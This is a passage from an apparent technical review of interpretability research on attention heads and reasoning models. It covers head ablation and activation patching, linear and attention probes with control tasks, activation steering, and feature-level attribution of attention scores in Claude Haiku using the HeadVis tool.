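To test the heads' importance, the researchers zeroed the outputs of 5 to 10 heads at a time in two distilled DeepSeek models. They compared the effect of removing emergent heads with that of removing heads found only in the base model's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

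| Model | Heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Base model | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Base model | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
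| 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, disabling emergent heads lowered all four scores, which fits the idea that they support reasoning. But disabling base-model heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the larger model, disabling emergent heads raised three of the four scores, and disabling any of the three groups of heads raised the AIME 2024 score. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and many of these differences could be noise. The results do not establish that emergent heads are generally necessary for reasoning. Scores fell to zero when the TriviaQA heads were disabled, but this is uninformative too, since a model that can no longer write coherent text would also score zero.

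The training histories are more consistent. Park and colleagues extracted circuits every 100 steps while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. When the model learned to imitate written solutions, many new heads entered the circuit. About half had appeared by step 100, and most remained. With GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Li and colleagues also used, fewer heads appeared, and many dropped out as the reward rose and fell. These observations show which heads the gradient method selects at each stage. Determining what the heads do would require further tests.

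One such test changed the strength of heads found early in GRPO training. Multiplying these heads' outputs by 1.3 in the original model raised its score on the MATH benchmark from 56 to 60, and halving them instead raised it from 56 to 63. Both changes lowered the AIME 2024 score, which fell from 13.3 to 3.3 when the outputs were halved. If the heads simply helped or hindered on a benchmark, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects. The model's scores evidently depend on these heads, but the results don't support a simple description of their role.

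The results also depend on the type of ablation. In a pilot test on AMC with the smaller DeepSeek model, mean ablation lowered accuracy from about 60% to about 50% whether it was applied to five emergent heads or five base-model heads, so it did not distinguish the two groups. Park and colleagues chose zero ablation partly for this reason. They also note that reasoning prompts vary too much in length and content to provide a good average. They therefore interpret a large drop in accuracy only as evidence that the model needs the heads when it loses them completely.

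### Patching written reasoning into a direct answer

While these ablations remove something, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tried to add something by transferring activations from a run with written steps to a run without them. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that had not been specially trained to reason, and 32 short arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP benchmark. One prompt contained an example with worked steps, so the model wrote its own steps, while the other contained an example with only an answer, so the model answered directly. Both prompts led to the phrase "The answer is".

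For every token of the written steps, the researchers took the output of each head and patched it into the direct run, just after that phrase. They then used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how close the model's next-token probabilities came to those of the run with written steps. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. No single head made a meaningful difference, so they grouped the tokens by part of speech, selected the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all the selected heads at once. This reduced the average divergence from 0.387 to 0.242.

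When the activations came from the steps of a different problem, the divergence still fell to 0.259, almost 90% of the earlier reduction. Those activations could not contain results for the current problem. Most of the effect may therefore reflect a general signal, such as that worked steps have just ended and a number should follow, rather than the heads carrying intermediate results from the written steps to the answer.

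Selection may also have contributed to the improvement, because the researchers chose heads separately for each problem using the same measure they reported. But random activations selected in a similar way did not produce the improvement, so selection alone is unlikely to explain it.

Dura and colleagues then set the selected heads' outputs to zero. The table shows accuracy in percent when the model solved a bare equation, answered a word problem directly, or wrote out its steps first.

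| Heads disabled | Bare equation | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 31.3 | 65.6 |
| Selected with activations from the steps | 9.4 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Selected with random activations | 18.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Selected at random | 34.4 | 15.6 | 37.5 |

The selected heads matter to this model. When they were removed, it solved none of the 32 problems with written steps, compared with 21 when intact and 12 when randomly selected heads were removed. But the selected heads are not specific to written reasoning, since removing them also reduced correct answers on bare equations from 11 to 3. Heads chosen because they responded strongly to random activations were almost as important, and removing them left 4 correct answers with written steps. Some failures had little to do with reasoning. In these, the model omitted the phrase "The answer is" or mixed in material from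 the example problem. Dura and colleagues describe the heads as a distributed set that supports reasoning and other functions.

### Unusual states, contrasts and tasks

Joint patching also puts the model in a state that it would never reach in normal operation. At a single position, one head's output may come from a verb, another's from a digit and a third's from a full stop. Later layers were not trained on such combinations, so their response may be poor evidence of how they process ordinary text. Ablation has the same weakness, particularly when it removes many heads. Mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, reduces the problem, but the head may never produce that average on real text.

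Every patching result depends on the contrast between two texts. Suppose one head signals that the next word should be a name, and another signals which name. If the two texts differ only in their names, the first head's output is the same for both, so patching it changes nothing. The experiment would miss that head, even though the model might continue with "the" or "him" without it. The result also depends on which components researchers choose to patch. Wang and colleagues mapped only attention heads, but when they disabled all the feed-forward blocks after the first, GPT-2 could no longer do the task.

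Most of these methods also work best when the answer is a single token that follows directly from the prompt. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of someone turning left and right in a room and asked what the person would see. They used path patching to identify a small number of important heads, and named them only after measuring their effects. For example, some heads gather the candidate objects and others select one. Retraining just these heads improved accuracy, which is some evidence that they were useful ones to find. But the researchers analysed only direct answers, although most of the models they tested with a reasoning mode did better when they reasoned first.

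Finally, a circuit may not hold outside the texts used to find it. Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict that GPT-2 would make more mistakes if both names occurred twice, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences and 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The prediction was correct, but the heads that normally attend to the second "John" now also attended to the second "Mary". The original analysis had not covered this behaviour, because none of its sentences mentioned Mary twice.

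## What probes show that attention plots do not

Ablation and patching can show that an output depends on a head, but not what information the head supplies. Researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that read activations, to find out what a model has stored at a position. For example, a probe at the "=" in "2 + 3 =" could test whether the vector there already contains the sum.

### How a probe works

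To train a probe, researchers run a model on many texts, save the activation vector at chosen positions and label each vector. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, takes the vector at the last token of each reasoning step and labels it with the arithmetic operation in that step. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

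p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Suppose the vectors have two entries, the weights w are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1. The vector (2, −1) gives a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, while (0, 1) gives −0.5 and 0.38. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

The probe then has to label vectors from texts it has not seen. Vectors from one trace resemble each other, so the test traces should come from different problems than the training traces. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) divided their questions into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four. Accuracy can mislead if most labels are the same, so many studies report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores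 a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

A probe can find information that no attention plot displays. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted a model's final answer from activations recorded before the model wrote any reasoning. For Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC was 0.999 on questions about anachronisms and 0.878 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. An attention plot of such a response could still show strong attention from the answer tokens to the reasoning.

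A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with about 50 candidate answers. In one version, when the model chose a wrong candidate, a probe on its final layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time.

### Control tasks

With enough capacity and training data, a probe can learn to work out a property that the model never represented. If a vector identifies its word, for instance, a probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise. In their control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. The model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its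 label. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes sort words into nouns and verbs. The first scores 96% on the real labels and 94% on random ones, so its selectivity is 2 points. The second scores 95% and 60%, so its selectivity is 35 points. The second probe is better evidence that the model represents the distinction, although it is slightly less accurate.

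Hewitt and Liang found such a gap in ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. They trained probes to assign 45 grammatical labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. A linear probe still reached 96.3% when they replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence of what training has taught a model.

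*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unnatural because their labels are random. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control, so the best possible probe for the control memorises each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74% on random labels and looked unselective, which contradicted the paper's other tests. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations, which also penalises a probe for needing a larger model or more data. Selectivity is still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model.

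For reasoning traces, a probe that memorises words is probably a smaller problem than one that relies on clues in the text. A trace full of "wait" and "let me check" is more likely to be wrong, so a probe could predict errors from the hesitant style without detecting any judgement of correctness. The natural control is a second classifier that sees only the text.

### Steering as a test of use

Steering can test whether a direction affects the output. Researchers replace an activation h with

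h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. If v represents "the answer is yes", adding it should make "yes" more likely and subtracting it should make "yes" less likely. Both effects should be larger than those of a random vector of the same length.

Setting v to the probe's weights w can steer the model in the wrong direction. Suppose a property adds 1 to the first entry of a vector, while unrelated noise adds the same random amount to both entries. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are 1 and −1. Steering along these weights also lowers the second entry, which the property never affects. The difference between the average vectors with and without the property is (1, 0), which is a better steering direction. If steering along w doesn't change the model's output, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model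 ignores the property.

Mehrafarin and Konstas studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, using one prompt that asked for written steps and another that asked for only the answer. They patched individual activations from the written steps into the answer-only run and labelled each activation by whether that run then answered correctly. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Probes trained on one task and tested on another averaged 0.71 and 0.67 when the tasks were of the same type, and 0.65 and 0.62 when they were of different types.

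For each question, they then built a direction from the averages of its successful and failed activations, and rotated one activation of the direct run towards it. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, above the 69% and 77% the models reached with written steps. Rotating towards the failed average instead lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%.

These activations can determine the answer. But to build each direction, the researchers had to know the right answer and select activations that had produced it. On a yes-or-no question, any activation that favours "yes" counts as successful if "yes" is correct, whether or not it contains any reasoning. Averaging the directions over a whole task removed the gain (46% and 50%), so the experiment did not find a general direction for solving problems.

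### Heads selected by a probe

Probes can also use the outputs of individual heads, which is a more direct way to assign roles than looking at the shape of a plot. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o break questions into simpler ones and label each with one of eight functions, such as retrieval, recalling knowledge, calculation or logical reasoning. Six Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 9 billion parameters then answered the 3,402 subquestions that remained after human checks. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict the function from the outputs of all heads, and used gradients to find the heads that contributed most to each prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected 59 heads for calculation and 139 for inference.

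They then removed the selected heads by multiplying their outputs by 0.001, and counted how many answers stayed similar to those of the intact model. Removing the retrieval heads from Llama-3.1-8B left 8% of answers similar, compared with 85% after removing the same number of random heads. For the calculation heads, the figures were 66% and 83%. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the calculation heads changed fewer answers than removing random ones.

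The roles of retrieval and knowledge-recall heads are also less distinct than their names suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the knowledge-recall heads left 75% of retrieval answers similar, so those heads matter little for retrieval. But on knowledge-recall questions, removing the retrieval heads left only 33% of answers similar, slightly fewer than the 38% left after removing the knowledge-recall heads. On a second similarity measure, removing the knowledge-recall heads had the larger effect on these questions, as expected.

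Ma and colleagues also measured accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems and 49 questions whose answers appear in a given paragraph. To amplify a head, they steered it by shifting its output along the difference between its average outputs for correct and incorrect answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they changed the calculation heads for the mathematics problems and the retrieval heads for the paragraph questions.

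| Model | Maths: intact | Heads removed | Heads amplified | Paragraph: intact | Heads removed | Heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 | 38 | 84 | 57 | 0 | 63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 34 | 66 | 37 | 0 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94 | 34 | 94 | 57 | 14 | 61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91 | 37 | 92 | 51 | 12 | 69 |

Removing the heads had large effects, while amplifying them had mostly small ones. With amplification, the model solved at most two more mathematics problems out of 100, a gain well within chance, and answered between two and nine more of the 49 paragraph questions correctly. These results compare the changed model only with the intact one, not with a model that has lost random heads.

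The models depend on the selected heads, but it is less certain that these heads perform the functions they are named for. Answers to calculation questions contain more numbers than other answers, so the classifier could have picked out heads that carry numbers, and removing those would also disrupt arithmetic. In one example, a model without its calculation heads still wrote fluently about solving two equations but stated that 27 × 4 is 100.

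### Probes for correct intermediate answers

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, rechecks it and tries again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations distinguish right intermediate answers from wrong ones. They used five distilled DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They split the traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another language model judge whether each intermediate answer was right, and trained a probe on the last layer's vector at the end of each piece. Many of the best probes were linear.

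On the MATH benchmark, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model was right 80% of the time. A classifier that labelled every answer "correct" would do nearly as well, because about 77% of the model's intermediate answers in the training data were correct. The probe's AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-based model reached 91% accuracy on AIME, where only 55% of the answers in the training data were correct, but that test had just 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems.

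The next table shows AUROCs for the Llama-based model when the probe is applied to a new data set. KnowLogic contains logic puzzles, and the other data sets contain mathematics problems.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics sets, but those trained on mathematics did poorly on logic. Predicted probabilities also became unreliable on new data. For the MATH probe, the average gap between predicted and actual success was 0.03 on its own data and 0.28 on AIME. Transfer also varied between models. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K.

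Zhang, Chen and colleagues then stopped the Llama-based model as soon as the probe was at least 85% confident in an intermediate answer. This cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that the model encodes whether an answer is correct but doesn't fully use that information. The result shows that the information is useful to someone outside the model, but it doesn't show how much of it the model already uses when deciding whether to continue.

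Part of the signal may also be visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe, a small transformer that reads activations from successive steps, predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences and the position of the answer, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

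The probe also often missed one kind of failure. Subhnil and colleagues used repeated continuations to identify wrong traces that could still have succeeded until a particular step. In the larger model, the probe rated 81% of these traces as more likely right than wrong. No single probe they tested located that step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the trace's length. Other properties may be easier to read from activations than from text, as Nikankin and colleagues found for necessary steps.

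Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, asked whether steering could use a correctness signal. They point out that Zhang, Chen and colleagues read only the last layer, where nearly all the computation for the next token is already done. Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with 3 million parameters on a version of Countdown in which the model marks each return to an earlier state. The model was small enough for them to test every layer and head. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace.

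Steering the model along the probes' directions did not make it more accurate, and neither did steering with average differences or with vectors optimised to produce correct answers. In a comparison of attention-head interventions on 256 problems, the best results were five answers corrected and three made wrong. Steering all 22 heads along the probe directions corrected three answers and made seven wrong. The interventions changed the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked, so they were not too weak to affect its behaviour.

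One explanation is that a signal meaning "this is going well" does not specify which numbers to combine next. It could influence whether a model stops or checks its work, as the verification heads did in Lee and colleagues' Countdown model, without helping it find a solution. The experiment used one tiny model and one puzzle, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

### Attention and probes on court cases

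The legal project by JeaniceK and colleagues comes closest to a side-by-side comparison of attention and probes on reasoning traces. They completed it in five days at the end of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. They generated 92 fictional criminal cases and asked models to reason about each one and return a verdict of innocent or guilty. In 18 cases, the verdict varied enough between attempts for them to call the case ambiguous.

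The attention analysis compared the average attention each sentence received with the effect of resampling that sentence, as in *Thought Anchors*. The correlation was only 0.23. Recent sentences received the most attention whether or not they mattered, and most of the influential sentences received less than average. The sentence containing the verdict did not consistently attend to the influential sentences either.

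The probes measured which way the model was leaning after each sentence of its trace. Each probe cut the trace at that point, inserted "VERDICT:" and recorded the model's raw score for "innocent" minus its score for "guilty". In a drug case, a sentence about the large quantity and the suspicious equipment moved this measure sharply towards guilty, and the defendant's explanation in the next sentence brought it back to neutral. In some traces, it switched from favouring one verdict to favouring the other near the end.

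They trained six kinds of probe on 16 cases to predict this score without the inserted word. The best was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, averages the activations using those weights and applies a linear formula to the result. These weights are separate from the model's own attention weights. On held-out cases, the sign of the probe's prediction matched the model's leaning for up to 95% of sentences, compared with at most 85% for a linear probe on a plain average.

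The 95% is a good result, but it is probably not as far above guessing as it looks. Some of the other probes matched only 23 to 33% of signs, apparently because they always predicted the same verdict. If so, always predicting the opposite verdict would have matched roughly 70 to 75%. Accuracy did not drop systematically on ambiguous cases. In other domains that required a judgement, the results were mixed to poor.

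*Reasoning Theater* (2026) also found attention probes more effective, this time in the much larger models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Linear probes at single positions could hardly predict the final answer from a trace, but attention probes could, from roughly the middle layers onwards in DeepSeek-R1 and from earlier layers in GPT-OSS. This is likely because the model updates its answer at only a few tokens, which a probe has to find first. The attention probes did transfer from a broad multiple-choice exam to graduate-level science questions.

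The legal project's 0.23 for attention and 95% for probes cannot be compared directly. The probes ran on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while the resampling used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a small Qwen model. The Qwen resampling covered only five cases, with ten continuations each, and the published attention examples also came from that model. Attention was used to predict which sentences change the verdict, whereas the probe predicted only which verdict the model currently favoured. Nobody tested whether a probe could predict a sentence's influence, or whether a classifier trained on attention weights could predict the currently favoured verdict.

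The project's other results fit the earlier warnings about local patterns and copying. When the researchers deleted a sentence, the next one usually changed most, which produced a band near the diagonal. One of the strongest long-range effects linked two sentences that both began "The prosecution says" and mentioned the threshold, so the model may only have been matching words. Deleting a fact from the charges mainly affected sentences that repeated it. The DeepSeek model's receiver heads were mostly in its later layers. Different measures of importance seldom picked out the same sentences.

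*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using both attention and activations to predict whether a model had correctly answered a question about an image. How sharply the model focused on one part of the image had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.012). The best classifier trained on attention features reached an AUROC of 0.725, while a linear probe on a single activation vector reached 0.956. Attention still mattered to the answers, since hiding the 30% of the image that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 points in one model and 11 in another.

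## Tracing why a head attends where it does

Probes show what information a position holds, and attention plots show which positions a head draws on, but neither explains why a head scores one position higher than another. A bright cell in a plot could result from a matching word, a shared topic or the distance between positions. Because the score is a dot product of two vectors, researchers can split it into parts and see which ones made it high.

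### A score as a sum over pairs of features

The split requires a list of the features active at each position. Researchers usually get one from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. They label each feature by reading texts in which it is active. The vector at a position then becomes

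x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + b + e

Each f is the direction of a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature at this position. The term b is the same at every position, and the error e is the part the dictionary does not reconstruct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used such lists to explain attention scores in Claude Haiku 3.5. A head multiplies the vector at the attending position by a matrix W_Q to get the query, and the vector at the attended position by a matrix W_K to get the key. The dot product of query and key therefore multiplies out into one term for every pair of features:

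score = sum over all pairs of aₘ · aₙ · cₘₙ, plus terms that involve b or e

cₘₙ = (W_Q fₘ) · (W_K fₙ) / √d

Feature m is at the attending position and feature n is at the attended position. The terms can be positive or negative, and they add up exactly to the score. The QK attributions of that cell are these terms sorted by size.

The coefficients c come from the model's weights alone, so researchers can compute them in advance. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) plots them for an attention head and finds them sparse, with one pair of features interacting much more strongly than any other. In models with RoPE, the coefficients also change with the distance between the two tokens, which a list of features does not show.

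Kamath and colleagues give an example in which a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue", using heads that attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue". The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is the one they found:

| Feature at the second "Mary" | With "token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" | With "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
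|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The four terms add up to a score of 4.8. Nearly all of it comes from two independent matches, one on the preceding word and one on the kind of name. Without the "Mary" feature, the score would still be 1.7. An attention plot shows a single bright cell and doesn't reveal that two matches produced it.

The same approach works for a head's output. The effect of a feature s at the attended position on a feature t at the attending position, through one head, is

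effect = attention weight × aₛ × aₜ × (fₜ · O V fₛ)

Here V is the matrix that produces the value vectors, and O converts them for the residual stream. A head that attends to "Sue" makes it more likely as the next word if the last factor is positive, and less likely if it is negative, as GPT-2's negative name movers did with names. Kamath and colleagues use "head loading" to mean a head's share of a link between two features.

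### What attribution graphs left out

Both calculations fill a gap in attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced earlier in 2025. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced one output. Its nodes are features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributed to later ones. The researchers treated the attention weights as fixed numbers so that these contributions could simply be added up. As a result, the graph could show that information moved from one word to another, but not which head moved it or why that head attended there.

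For some prompts, the graph left out the whole explanation. When a passage mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended with a second "Aunt", the graph had a strong arrow from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". This showed that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there.

Adding the heads was difficult because the number of chains of heads that can carry information between two layers grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer and at most one head. With this method, however, arrows through the feed-forward blocks are no longer exact sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

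With this change, the "Aunt Sally" case separates into the two steps of induction. Previous-token heads first record at "Sally" that the preceding word was "Aunt". Other heads later attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

A plot shows the first step as a cell just below the main diagonal. The largest terms in its score came from content, with a first name at the attending position and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the attended one. Cheng and colleagues' slash heads produce the same cell regardless of the words. Position may have contributed here too, since Kamath and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Still, the case shows that a cell next to the diagonal need not be due to position alone.

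They tested the second step by changing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They made this change only in the calculation of attention scores, and only in the heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10% of all heads. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate. When they froze the attention of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

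### Why the model picks one answer over another

A multiple-choice question shows more clearly what the method adds. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C, Haiku answers "B". The heads that carry "B" to the answer attend to that option's tokens because "correct answer" features are active on them. These features match a constant part of the query, so the heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and the match is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by weakening the features on option B and adding them to A or C.

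This explains how the model finds the option it has already marked as correct, but only partly explains how it marks that option. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war. Error terms obscure any further input that comes from other tokens.

Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow, a useful case for understanding how models check their work. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted, and another group attended between the same words when they didn't. The researchers call these concordance heads and discordance heads. They had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear sign of that.

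Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads moved attention from the first group to the second and turned the model's "Yes" into "No". Amplifying the output of a single head of either kind was also enough to flip an answer, although turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change than the reverse.

The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 is 23. At "23", a feature for numbers that go up in fives interacted with "5", which raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. Replacing 5 with 6 reversed both effects. The researchers again saw no clear evidence that the model had first calculated the sum. In these heads, a bright cell from a result to one of its operands reflects a check, although it could be mistaken for arithmetic, and whether it means "right" or "wrong" depends on the head. Haiku answered these questions without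 writing any steps, so whether reasoning models check the results in their traces this way has yet to be tested.

Similarly, when Haiku gives the opposite of "petit" in French, a few heads turn features for "small" into features for "large". Weakening the "opposite" features in these heads' queries made the model offer "petit" itself and synonyms such as "faible". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar link between "large" and "small", in which a small set of heads both selects the word and converts it into its opposite.

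### Browsing heads with HeadVis

All these cases start from a chosen prompt, and a head may do something else on other text. HeadVis, a tool that Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, starts from a head and shows the texts on which it attends most strongly. It also calculates QK and OV attributions for any pair of tokens, using a dictionary of 10 million features, and Anthropic's internal version lets users try new sentences. The four heads that the researchers describe in Haiku 3.5 show how much attention patterns leave out. They are also the best argument for looking at the patterns, because for most of these heads the patterns led to a hypothesis that other tests could check.

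The first head was found using an induction score, which is the average attention a head gives to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Heads with high scores in early layers mostly copy literally, while many in the middle layers match more loosely. The score misses these looser matches because it counts only identical tokens.

At the end of the word "gleam" in a poem, one of these heads attends to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so this is not literal induction, and from the plot alone the line break could be mistaken for an attention sink. The QK attributions show that the head attends there because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV attributions show that the head reads a line break and promotes one, as an ordinary copying head would. The head therefore predicts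 the end of a line from a rhyme, and it differs from literal induction only in how it matches. Other heads of this kind match words across languages, opposites, family relations such as aunt and uncle, or the first items of two lists.

### A head with three behaviours

The second head was already known to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Its attention patterns showed two more behaviours. Haiku's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and the head attends from the second to the first, for example from "776" to "1". It also attends from later parts of long words to earlier ones, such as from "ability" to "interpret".

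Luger and colleagues checked whether these behaviours differ inside the head as much as they appear to a reader. They took the head's queries, keys and outputs for the strongest token pairs and projected each set onto the few directions in which it varied most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three projections. A stricter test would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original. The researchers have not done this, but they are fairly confident that the behaviours are distinct.

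In a plot, the years and the split words would both appear as bright cells just below the main diagonal. A reader who mistook the head for a previous-token head would misinterpret both and have no reason to connect them with line breaks.

When the researchers ran through all the years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986. The attributions had suggested that it treated every year from 1000 to 1999 alike, because they paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had shown the cutoff, which the researchers do not explain. Each attribution correctly described one example, but the rule inferred from several of them was wrong for the most recent years, and only a systematic test of the inputs could reveal the error.

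### A head that tokens do not explain

The third head helps answer multiple-choice questions, so one might call it an answer-selection head. But none of the texts on which it attended most strongly contained such a question. Its attention patterns gave only a vague idea of its function, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of heads in the middle layers. The projections didn't help either, because the activations formed a single cloud.

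The attributions suggested that the head played a more general role, copying content from the attended token whatever the text. Its keys matched features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and its queries matched features indicating that the model was about to produce such content. The researchers saw this in a multiple-choice question, a text that classified sentiments, and a dialogue between two speakers.

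The features were different each time, so this may be one behaviour or several that look alike. The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to nearly the same direction. The closest ones were also about relevant content, although they were almost unrelated to "correct answer" in the residual stream. For the second head's year behaviour, by contrast, the closest features were all about years.

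The researchers' best guess is that the third head has a single, broad behaviour. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test. A phrase such as "attends to relevant content" fits almost any text after the fact, and so do descriptions such as "tracks the reasoning", which researchers have given to heads in reasoning models.

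### The foreign city

The fourth head attends between places, people and teams, with no apparent consistent rule. In a text about basketball, it attended to the player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. This suggested that the head might favour items that do not belong together. Sentences written to test this idea supported it. In one, the head attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country listed that is outside Europe.

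Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The rate expected by chance is 20%.

The cause is the direction of the queries and keys. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. After subtracting the average over all countries and cities, they found a mean similarity of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and 0.01 for cities in other countries. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a positive similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

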